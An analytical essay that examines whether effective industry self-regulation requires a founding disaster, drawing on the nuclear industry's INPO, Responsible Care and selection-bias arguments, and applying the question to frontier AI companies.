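# Does effective industry self-regulation need a founding disaster? Selection, confounding and the case of frontier AI

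## The claim and what would make it true

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement under which the firms in one industry set rules for one another, monitor compliance and enforce the rules through a common body. Early merchant guilds worked this way, and US stock exchanges still police their own brokers. In industries where a single accident can kill or frighten a great many people, the best-known safety bodies tend to date from just after a catastrophe:

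- After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.
- After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, chemical makers in Canada and then the United States adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme.
- After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators.
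- After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew up in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US oil industry's trade association set up the Center for Offshore Safety.

People now cite the pattern in arguments about frontier AI developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that build the most capable AI models. If an effective safety body needs a disaster behind it, these companies will not police one another well until AI has had an accident like Three Mile Island, and trying to build such a body sooner is a waste of effort. Whether this follows depends on what the pattern is evidence for, and writers on the subject use it to make quite different claims.

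A founding disaster here means an accident that causes grave harm, or fear of it, and that people blame on the industry. It must also come shortly before the industry sets up its self-regulatory body, and the founders must give it as their reason. The definition includes feared harm because one based on deaths would exclude Three Mile Island, the standard example. Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a legal study that looks to the nuclear and chemical programmes for lessons about banking, records that the accident injured no one, though the clean-up cost over $1 billion. At Bhopal, as many as four thousand people died.

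### Four claims in one sentence

"Effective self-regulation comes from disasters" can mean any of the following:

1. **Necessity.** Without a founding disaster, no industry builds an effective body.
2. **Sufficiency.** After a grave enough accident, an industry does build one. (A "founding" disaster has a body after it by definition, so this claim has to be about grave accidents in general.)
3. **Probability.** A grave accident makes an effective body more likely than it would otherwise have been.
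4. **Timing.** The body was coming anyway, and the accident only fixed the date.

These claims support different advice. Telling AI companies not to bother with self-regulation before an accident makes sense only if a disaster is necessary. Expecting the industry to regulate itself effectively after an accident requires the separate claim that a disaster is sufficient. The worst combination is necessity without sufficiency, because the accident would have to happen and self-regulation might still fail. If only the timing claim holds, the dispute is about how much damage happens in the meantime, which matters for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

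### Who holds which

Hardly anyone says outright that effective self-regulation requires a founding disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, comes closest when it says that many industries brought in rigorous third-party oversight "only after serious incidents compelled action". Its leading example is US drug approval, which became mandatory after a sulfanilamide medicine killed over 100 people in 1937. But the claim is about oversight by outsiders, covers many industries rather than all, and appears in the same passage as a case that points the other way. Aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, and the crashes that led to tighter standards came decades later. The paper also expresses hope for progress on AI "without catastrophe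 as a necessary catalyst", which suggests that it does not treat disaster as indispensable.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looks at first like a stronger witness for necessity. In 1975 Congress amended the law on nuclear liability so that every US operator would help pay, after the fact, for excess losses from a major accident at anyone's plant. Each firm therefore had money riding on the others' safety four years before Three Mile Island. Yet the operators built no effective body "until they experienced a major catastrophe". This is better evidence than a list of successes, because it compares one industry before and after, with much the same firms and plants. It is still one industry, though, and Trout adds that the operators also started paying premiums upfront, so more than one thing changed. For AI he draws the opposite of the necessity claim: "there is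 no reason the frontier AI industry can't be proactive". (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and his remedy is an insurance mandate.)

Other writers give the order of events, which doesn't settle what the utilities would have done without Three Mile Island. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, says that the industry "reacted immediately" to the accident and that no legislation or executive order produced INPO. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the industry created INPO after regulation and insurance "both failed to avert Three Mile Island". He wants Congress to require a government-supervised body for AI before a disaster, arguing that the worst harms may be irreversible.

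Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, presents the nuclear industry as a "blueprint" in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Live Science. He hopes that AI firms "learn that lesson before they learn the cost of ignoring it". This hope assumes that a founding disaster is not necessary, because a blueprint would not help if only an accident could make firms build a self-regulatory body. The condition Bhardwaj does set is that private coordination works only within a wider system of public authority. His reading is common among people who draw lessons for AI from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, lists the need to prevent harm proactively among its central lessons.

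Omarova does not think a disaster is sufficient for effective self-regulation. She lists the conditions that seem to have helped create the nuclear and chemical programmes, then warns that their presence "does not guarantee that an effective system of self-regulation will arise". Writing soon after Deepwater Horizon, she thought the spill might be a far more serious environmental disaster than Three Mile Island but might not change the oil industry's habits for the time being.

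She does hold the probability claim, that firms are "more likely to self-regulate" under strong political and social pressure, "typically as a result of a major disaster". Pressure is one of several factors she lists, along with active public interest groups, a threat of direct regulation, firms with similar interests, committed leaders, and a sense among firms that the industry's survival is at stake.

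That last item comes from Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, whose 1997 article *Industry Self-Regulation* both Omarova and Trout draw on. Their best examples are nuclear power and chemicals, but in the passage that Omarova quotes, they make a weaker claim than that a disaster is necessary. The circumstances "most conducive to successful self-regulation", they write, are "probably" those in which industry leaders believe that prosperity, perhaps even survival, depends on some form of self-control. A disaster is one way to create that belief. Omarova takes an example from the same article that didn't involve a catastrophe. After unrestrained fishing had led to violent conflict and higher costs, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey drew up lists of eligible fishermen and rotated the fishing spots among them.

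When this literature identifies a necessary condition for effective self-regulation, it is usually government involvement. Omarova reports a broad consensus that self-regulation succeeds only within a formal framework of public regulation. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry, likewise calls government intervention "necessary" for the industry to perform its self-regulatory role.

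None of these writers explicitly makes the timing claim, but anyone who thinks that firms act mainly to head off legislation comes close to it. Aram Gavoor, a law professor whom City Journal quotes with approval, writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". On that view, an accident matters because it makes legislation more imminent, and some later pressure could have had the same effect. The chemical industry might be such a case. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes Responsible Care as a response to negative public perception of the industry, and a chapter from the US National Academies cites polls in which much of the public thought that chemical companies had no self-control and took no responsibility for their operations. Such widespread distrust could perhaps have produced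 a programme without Bhopal, but the polls date from around the programme's American launch, years after the leak, so they don't show whether the distrust came before the leak.

### Effective, strong and well regarded

All four claims use the word "effective", which needs a definition that does not depend on a body's reputation. An effective body makes its members' conduct or safety record better than it would otherwise have been. Let H₁ be the harm that members cause with the body in place, and H₀ the harm that the same firms would have caused over the same years without it. The body's effect is H₀ − H₁, and the body is effective if this is positive.

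Nobody observes H₀. A fall in accidents after the founding date can't substitute for it, because regulators also tighten their rules after a disaster, frightened managers take more care with or without a new institute, and a more ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one. Trout similarly defines the effect of insurance relative to a baseline, typically legal liability alone, but he finds it "quite difficult" to judge how many Three Mile Islands there would have been without the insurer that already covered the operators in 1979.

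An industry's reputation can improve while H₁ stays the same. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the management scholar Andrew King calls Responsible Care a success "from a financial perspective", because after it began, an accident at one chemical firm did much less damage to the share prices of the others. Barnett and King likewise conclude that the programme reduced spillovers from its participants to the wider industry. The smaller share-price losses benefited shareholders, but they reflect what investors believed and don't show whether the plants leaked less.

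Strength is also distinct from effectiveness. A strong body inspects its members and has serious penalties. An outsider can judge this from the rulebook and the inspection record, whereas effectiveness depends on results. The two probably go together. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. This counts as a finding only if researchers measure strength and effectiveness separately, because it would be true by definition if "effective" just meant "has inspectors".

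Omarova's study examines how the nuclear and chemical programmes came into existence, and she states that she is not asking whether they achieved their goals. Her evidence therefore bears on whether disasters help self-regulatory bodies form. The argument about AI also needs to connect the formation of such bodies to their results.

### Disaster, threat, structure, body

Suppose that effective bodies do turn up more often after disasters. There are several ways for that to happen, and a small causal diagram keeps them apart. An arrow means "helps to cause":

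- disaster → threat of legislation → body
- disaster → body
- industry structure alters how much force these arrows have

In the top line, the threat of legislation is an *intermediate step* (statisticians say "mediator") between the disaster and self-regulation. The accident alarms legislators, and the firms, expecting costly laws, create a body to forestall them. Devanney is right that no statute created INPO, while Omarova, following Rees's book on the institute, names an immediate threat of legislation as a powerful catalyst. These accounts are compatible because a threat can move firms to act without becoming law. The second arrow covers the other ways a disaster can lead firms to regulate themselves, such as by damaging their shared reputation or making them fear a repeat.

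In the diagram, industry structure is a *moderator*, a condition that changes the size of a cause's effect. The same accident might lead a few dozen similar utilities to form a strong self-regulatory body but thousands of varied manufacturers to form a weak one.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them occur together even when neither causes the other. The danger of an industry's operations is an obvious candidate, since it leads to accidents and also gives firms a reason to organise. In an invented example, ten of twenty industries handle materials that could kill thousands and ten do not. Eight of the dangerous industries have a disaster, as do two of the less dangerous ones. Half of the dangerous industries build an effective self-regulatory body whether or not they have had a disaster, which makes four of the eight that had one and one of the two that did not. None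 of the less dangerous industries builds a body. Overall, four of the ten industries with a disaster have an effective body, compared with one of the ten without. Disasters appear to quadruple the chance of having an effective body, even though they have no effect on it in this example.

The threat of legislation is harder to classify because its role depends on when it arose. If the accident produced the threat, the threat is an intermediate step between the disaster and self-regulation, and a researcher who compares only industries under equal threat will subtract part of the effect she set out to measure. If public alarm was already pushing legislators towards a law, that alarm is a confounder, because it also makes people more likely to treat the next accident as a disaster. A researcher who ignores it will overestimate the disaster's effect.

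If a disaster leads to effective self-regulation mainly through the threat of legislation, a legislature can make that threat without waiting for a disaster. But there may be no substitute for a disaster if it works mainly through fear that only a real accident can instil.

### What would refute each claim

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Necessity | One effective body in an industry that had no founding disaster |
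| Sufficiency | One industry that had a grave accident and then built no effective body |
| Probability | Effective bodies equally common with and without a grave accident, among industries alike in danger, structure and prior threat |
| Timing | Industries without an accident still lacking effective bodies long after otherwise similar industries built theirs |

A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity or sufficiency, provided nobody changes the definitions afterwards. Almost every industry has had some accident that a defender of necessity could call its founding disaster. The definition therefore requires that the accident happened shortly before the body was founded and that the founders gave it as their reason. A counterexample to necessity must also be a body that was effective in the sense of H₀ − H₁.

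No single case can refute the probability claim, just as one healthy smoker cannot refute the link between smoking and cancer. Testing it requires comparing rates, which means counting the industries that had accidents and built nothing as well as those that had no accident. Telling probability from timing also requires following industries over many years. The share with an effective body can be plotted by year for industries that had a grave accident and for comparable industries that did not. If the lower line eventually catches up, the accident changed only when the body was formed. If the gap stays open, it changed whether one was formed at all. Within a single industry, draft codes, committees and budgets from before the accident are evidence for timing, and their absence is evidence against it.

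The four cases that opened this section all pair a disaster with a self-regulatory body, so none of them could show that effective self-regulation is possible without a disaster. If one of those bodies turns out to have changed little, that case would be evidence that a disaster is not enough to make self-regulation effective.

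## The nuclear case: how an accident could produce a strong industry body

INPO is the best example for the view that effective self-regulation comes from disasters. It was founded only nine months after the accident and went on to inspect every nuclear power plant in the United States. The standard account is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic change afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. His title refers to a belief that spread among the industry's leaders that a disaster at any one plant would badly hurt them all.

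### From a stuck valve to a shared reputation

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew there made a similar mistake but caught it in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. James Ellis, INPO's president in 2010, later said the weaknesses exposed by the accident included poor training and a failure to share and use operating experience, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* from World Nuclear News, the industry's own news service.

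Utilities could have set up a body to share such lessons before 1979, but the accident gave well-run utilities a new reason to care about badly run ones. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential panel that studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, wrote in 2011 that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept nuclear power from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. Orders for new reactors had been falling since the mid-1970s, so the accident was not the only cause. But utilities with no connection to the plant suffered along with its owner. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," the chairman of one large utility told Claims Journal in 2010.

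A shared reputation doesn't automatically make anyone safer, because firms can also protect it by keeping quiet. Trout describes how, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damning information about both companies began to come out and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Those owners were protecting the industry's reputation, as INPO's founders were, but the public learned less as a result. Fear for a shared reputation leads to inspections only if executives think a meltdown will be harder to hide than sloppy work.

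The government also contributed to the founding. President Carter had appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its first recommendation to the industry was that utilities "set and police" their own standards of excellence, alongside strict standards from the federal regulator. The utilities created INPO in December 1979, two months after the commission reported.

### Inspections and a closed room

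INPO became strong gradually. It did not set up its own inspection process until a few years after its founding, and the National Commission stresses that it had to earn the utilities' acceptance over time.

By 2010 INPO was sending a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one visit. An inspection took five to six weeks, two of them on site. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant's staff dealt with mistakes, and its report was deliberately not a checklist. Inspectors on loan took what they had learned back to their utilities. INPO paid its own staff as much as the industry did, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that is common among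 government inspectors.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president meets privately with only the utilities' chief executives and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes this closed session as a forced ranking from best to worst. At the conference dinner, in front of all the attendees, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer likened to winning an Academy Award.

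The National Commission reported that about 40 per cent of sites had an INPO grade of 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. This could mean nearly all plants had become good, or that the graders had become lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because INPO keeps the grades confidential. It also removes the plant's name when it shares a lesson with the rest of the industry, but it does notify the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), of serious problems at particular plants.

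The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners, covers damage to their sites and charges less where INPO's rating is high. In a talk at Stanford, Ellis listed tough language, numerical grades, pressure from the industry and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants to account. All of these work best on executives who care what other executives think, and in the 1980s INPO had to deal with some who apparently did not.

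### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric operated two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found declining performance there in December 1984 and told the chief executive, James Everett, that they were worried about supervision and accountability. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", found the company's managers defensive, and sent a team back in April 1986 to check on progress. In October 1986 the inspectors raised the grade to 4. Pate described these events in a long letter to the utility's board in January 1988. The letter is public because the company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

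The plant kept running throughout these warnings. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, who did not act, and then to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explained that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The company's internal interviews included reports of rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

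The National Commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but at Peach Bottom the NRC ordered the shutdown fifteen months after INPO gave its lowest grade, and INPO had improved the grade in the meantime. INPO's inspectors had understood what was wrong with the management but could not get it changed. Pate admitted that conditions before the shutdown were worse than the company had told INPO.

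INPO made more progress once the reactors were shut. Pate briefed a committee of the company's directors in August 1987, and in September his inspectors rated the plant 5 again. When the company refused to show INPO its internal interviews, Pate argued with the chief operating officer until he agreed to share them. In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate told the directors that the trouble came from head office, that only people at the plant had lost their jobs over it, and that moving the same managers into different posts would not help. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the head of the NRC.

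Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, with a covering note claiming that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company named a new president and announced that Everett would retire.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows Rees in crediting INPO with orchestrating the removals. The National Commission says more cautiously that INPO "helped bring about" the change. The directors had other reasons to act. The reactors had been idle for nine months, and the shutdown eventually cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's chairman had also rebuked the executives in September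 1987, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times news column *The Nation* (1987).

The dates suggest that Pate's letter finally moved the directors, since the executives had survived the rebuke and the losses, and Austin left within a month of the letter. But it would probably have had much less effect on a company whose reactors were still earning money. Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could punish a utility the regulator had already shut down, but weak evidence that it could have done so without the shutdown. The episode may have made INPO stronger, because every other chief executive could see what had happened to Everett. Ellis also said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them, but World Nuclear News names no plants, so it is hard to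 judge how much persuading this took.

### Why 1979 and not 1975

The best argument that the accident caused the industry to create a strong body is based on timing. Nuclear power had only a few dozen owners, they ran similar reactors, and the public thought of them as one industry. These features made a strong body easier to build, but they were present in 1978 as well as in 1980. If the utilities had no such body in 1978 and created one in 1979, the explanation must include something that changed in between.

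This also partly addresses the concern that danger is a confounder. Reactors did not become more dangerous between 1978 and 1980, so danger alone can't explain why the utilities acted when they did.

Trout's comparison with 1975 helps rule out another explanation, that firms police one another as soon as they share one another's losses. The Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, had required utilities to share such losses since 1975, but by 1979 they had still not built an effective industry body.

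The utilities may have ignored this arrangement because the stakes were small. An operator owed nothing until an accident happened, and the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor for each accident. The clean-up at Three Mile Island alone cost about $1 billion, and the accident damaged the whole industry's prospects. So perhaps the utilities needed to experience a disaster, or perhaps they only needed to believe that one would be very expensive. A large enough insurance bill could create that belief without an accident. The 1975 comparison shows only that a small bill, owed after an accident, did not create it.

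The argument about timing also applies less to INPO's strength. An unchanging industry structure cannot explain why the utilities acted in 1979, but it may explain why they were able to build a body that carried out real inspections.

Between 1978 and 1980, a presidential commission told the industry to police itself, the NRC began to write stricter rules, and the public became more hostile. The accident set off or intensified all of these changes, so they are compatible with the view that it led to INPO. But they make it hard to know which of them the utilities were responding to, and whether a government could have applied the same pressure without a meltdown.

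Comparing 1978 with 1980 also doesn't show what the utilities would have done by 1990 if the valve at Three Mile Island had closed. They might have carried on as before, or Chernobyl might have frightened them into forming a similar body seven years later. Trout's account contains no sign that a body was already being formed, but four years without one is too short a period to show that the utilities would never have formed one.

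### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

Many writers assume that INPO made reactors safer. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) calls industry consortia "key to improving safety outcomes" in aviation and nuclear power. The National Commission was more careful and wrote that the transformation had "reportedly" brought significant, positive results.

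The industry's record improved. Ellis told the commission that a typical US reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and around 91 per cent by 2010. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which safety systems stop the reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

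However, much of the improvement in output seems to have come late. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after the accident. If the figure for the 1980s was about 63 per cent, output improved little in INPO's first decade. This is consistent with INPO taking years to gain authority, since it first removed a utility's chief executive in 1988. But a late rise also leaves more time for other causes to have contributed. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so an idle reactor cost its owner more, and larger companies with more experience began to buy plants.

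According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, the accident pushed both federal officials and the industry to develop stringent new safety standards. The NRC required better operator training, improvements to control rooms and more detailed emergency plans. It also required each shift to have a technical adviser, an engineer who could help the operators understand an unusual event. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also stresses regulation and enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture, if it ever had a robust one, to the protest movements that opposed new plants before the accident.

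Peach Bottom gives some reason to doubt that the new rules alone were enough. The people witnesses had seen asleep there included shift technical advisers. A regulator can require a company to employ an adviser but can't as easily make him care about the job, and INPO concentrated on such attitudes. The timing is also slight evidence against the view that federal enforcement accounted for all of the improvement, since The Nation describes a Republican Congress targeting that enforcement in the 1990s, when reactors' performance was apparently still improving.

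Suppose that automatic shutdowns fell by seven a year at a typical reactor. That total is a sum:

fall in shutdowns = effect of INPO + effect of new federal rules + effect of market pressure + effect of growing experience + everything else that changed

A before-and-after comparison gives the total on the left but can't divide it among the terms on the right, which may not be separate. For example, INPO's advice might have helped plants meet the federal rules, and fear of an NRC shutdown might have made executives listen to INPO.

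The usual solution would be to compare members with similar firms that stayed outside, but every US operator belongs to INPO. A researcher could instead compare plants that INPO first inspected in different years, or ask whether plants with a bad grade later improved faster than plants that had done almost as badly but scored one grade higher. The second comparison would need the grades, which INPO keeps confidential partly so that people will be frank with its inspectors. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the inspections work.

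No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, but how much this says about INPO's effect depends on how likely a meltdown was before INPO existed. A hundred reactors running for thirty years make 3,000 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that period would have been about 37 per cent (e⁻¹). If it had stayed at one per 500, the chance would have been about 0.25 per cent (e⁻⁶), so the clean record would be strong evidence that something had made reactors safer. The industry had not run long enough before Three Mile Island to establish which rate is closer to the truth. Even if the higher rate is closer, the credit might belong to the NRC.

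Output can be measured and automatic shutdowns happen often enough to count, but a plant can do well on both while becoming dangerous. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when they found a hole in the steel beside it. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked out over several years and eaten through about six inches of metal. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding the water in. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, as Three Mile Island did.

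INPO evaluated Davis-Besse regularly while the hole grew, and the NRC had inspectors based at the plant, but neither caught it. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until the middle of February 2002.

One missed hole does not show that INPO is ineffective, because there might have been several without it. But the miss does raise the question of how long a disaster's influence lasts. The National Commission observed that industries like nuclear power tend to become complacent after a long time without a major accident. If INPO works because executives remember Three Mile Island, it will weaken as they retire unless something else keeps up the pressure.

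## How the choice of cases can create the pattern

The belief that effective self-regulation comes from disasters rests on examples from several industries, not just nuclear power. Nearly all of those examples could involve a disaster even if disasters had no effect. Accidents make the self-regulatory bodies that follow them famous, while bodies that failed and accidents that led to no self-regulation are forgotten. Accidents are also common enough that some bodies would follow one by chance.

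Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they succeeded and then looking for what they share. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly this can mislead in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept organised labour weak, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression, compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982, and found no relationship. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, but scholars who studied only the five successes could not have seen this.

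Warnings like hers became common in political science. Collier and Mahoney open *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) by noting the "stern warnings" about selection bias that case-study researchers had received. The literature on self-regulation has the same bias if researchers start with bodies they already admire.

### Fame

A grave accident brings official inquiries, lawsuits and books, and the people who write them look closely at whatever the industry sets up next. A body founded in a year without such an accident gets much less attention, especially if it works well, because the accidents it prevents are never investigated. INPO is well known partly because of an accident in another industry, since the National Commission described its inspections in detail only after an oil rig had blown up.

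In an invented example, 20 industries have effective self-regulatory bodies, and ten of these were founded in response to a disaster. Writers cover 80 per cent of those ten and 10 per cent of the others. Readers therefore hear of nine effective bodies, eight of which were founded in response to a disaster, although only half of the 20 were.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more often writers cover the disaster-born bodies:

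odds among known bodies = true odds × (coverage of disaster-born bodies ÷ coverage of other bodies)

In this example, half of effective bodies were founded after a disaster, but writers are eight times as likely to cover those bodies as the others, so the odds among known bodies are eight to one. If writers were only twice as likely to cover them, the same eight-to-one record would imply true odds of four to one, and most effective bodies really would have been founded after a disaster. Nobody knows the real coverage ratio, because estimating it would require counting the bodies that nobody wrote about.

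If each of the ten quiet bodies has a 10 per cent chance of coverage, the chance that none of them gets any is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If none does, every effective body that readers have heard of will be disaster-born.

Choosing cases by region or industry can distort a sample even if a careful researcher ignores how famous the cases are. Geddes found that labour repression seemed to go with growth when she looked only at East Asia. Growth there was unusually high, so choosing countries by region came close to choosing them by growth. Writers on AI often look for lessons in dangerous industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. This is reasonable because AI may be dangerous too, but accidents are also most frequent and most frightening in these industries. A sample drawn from them will contain many disasters whether or not disasters help to create effective self-regulatory bodies.

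### Failures that nobody counts

Survivorship bias arises when failed cases have disappeared before anyone lists the cases to study. Geddes gives the example of a military innovation in the sixteenth century. If the states that failed to adopt it lost their wars and were absorbed by others, a historian who studied every eighteenth-century state would find the innovation in all of them. The historian could not show that the innovation had mattered, because there would be no states without it left for comparison.

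The missing failures hide a real cause in that example, but they can also make a useless practice look effective. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that managers learn from a biased sample, because the organisations they can observe are survivors and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Risky practices benefit most from this bias. Suppose that every cautious firm makes a profit of 5, while half the risky firms make 10 and the other half make nothing and close. Both strategies earn 5 on average, but someone who looks after the closures will see risky firms making 10 and cautious firms making 5, and will probably recommend taking risks.

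Something similar might happen with industry bodies. Firms that act in a hurry after an accident may create either an excellent body or an ineffective one that lapses within a few years, while firms with more time create something in between. The bodies founded in a hurry would then be no better on average, but those that survived would be better than the other surviving bodies. This effect of haste is a guess, and the example shows only that comparing survivors could not settle whether a founding disaster leads to better bodies.

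People also describe the same decision differently depending on how it turns out. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) quotes Denrell as saying that a decision looks like visionary management if it turns out well and like recklessness if it turns out badly. INPO's secrecy is easy to judge by outcome in this way. Because INPO has a good reputation, people explain its confidential grades as a way to keep plant staff frank. If an American reactor had melted down in 1995, the same people might have called the confidentiality a cover-up.

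Accidents that did not lead to a self-regulatory body are missing too. Suppose ten effective bodies were each founded after a disaster. How strongly they support the view that disasters produce self-regulation depends on how many industries had grave accidents. If 12 did, 83 per cent of them built an effective body, but if 200 did, only 5 per cent built one. Studying the ten successes more closely cannot show which rate is right, because they are the same in both cases.

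The date of a study can also affect its conclusion. Geddes re-examined an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who had suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Hirschman's case study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen from 33 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Data for the following decade showed no sign of such learning. A list of effective industry bodies likewise depends on when someone draws it up. Someone who listed INPO as effective in 2001 would not have known that acid was eating a hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse.

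### Coincidence

Some self-regulatory bodies would follow a disaster even if firms chose their founding dates at random. If serious accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in the t years before a given date is 1 − e^(−rt). That chance depends heavily on how common accidents are and how far back one looks.

| Average frequency of accidents | At least one in the preceding year | In the preceding 5 years | In the preceding 10 years |
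|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| One every three years | 28% | 81% | 96% |

The first row is plausible for a large, dangerous industry. The second row could describe the same industry if we also count foreign accidents and near misses, because almost any body would then be founded soon after one.

The timing of INPO's founding is unlikely to be a coincidence. The utilities founded it nine months after Three Mile Island, and if accidents happen once a decade on average, the chance of one in any given nine months is about 7 per cent. The founders also gave the accident as their reason. Their explanation is useful evidence, but founders have a motive to cite a recent accident even if they had other reasons to act, because it helps persuade reluctant firms to pay.

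Coincidence alone also cannot easily explain a list on which every body followed a disaster. If accidents happen about once a decade, and a body counts as following one when it was founded within five years of it, the chance that four bodies in a row would all follow one is about 2 per cent. But coincidence can produce a similar pattern if writers favour bodies that followed accidents. If 39 per cent of effective bodies happen to follow an accident, and writers are eight times as likely to cover those as the others, then 84 per cent of the effective bodies that people have heard of will have a disaster just before them, even if no accident caused anything.

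### The case for looking only at successes

Some political scientists think the warnings against selecting cases by their outcome go too far. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of an article first published in 1998, defends the practice as a way to test whether a condition is necessary. If effective bodies require a founding disaster, every effective body must have had one, and the direct way to check is to examine effective bodies. Disasters that produced no body are irrelevant to this test, because a necessary condition doesn't guarantee the outcome.

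Dion illustrates the point with evidence that Geddes had used against Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions, which holds in part that foreign military threats help cause them. Geddes looked in Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol described for revolutions within 20 years of a serious military defeat. A revolution followed one defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, but not the other seven. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, happened without such a defeat beforehand.

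The seven defeats are a serious problem for the claim that threats produce revolutions. Dion replies that if Skocpol meant that a threat is necessary for revolution, the defeats don't matter, and only Mexico and Nicaragua count against her. Geddes had conceded that a looser measure of threat might include those two countries, but she objected that it would also add dozens of country-years (one country in one year) with a threat and no revolution. Dion argues that these additional cases don't count against a claim of necessity either.

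The same reasoning applies to the view that AI companies will not regulate themselves well until they have had a disaster. Someone can hold this view and still accept that most accidents lead to nothing, or to weak bodies. Geddes's warning applies in full to the claims that a disaster is sufficient for an effective body or makes one more likely, because testing those claims requires knowing how often accidents led to nothing. She accepts that studies of successes are ideal for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes. She and Dion disagree about whether such studies can also test a theory, and Dion has the stronger argument when the theory is that something is necessary.

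In a 2000 article, Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz also developed a method for testing necessary conditions. Which method to use is still in dispute. In *Watching Your Posterior* (2002), Braumoeller and Goertz respond to Jason Seawright's rival technique, which they call a "fundamental critique" of their own procedure and Dion's.

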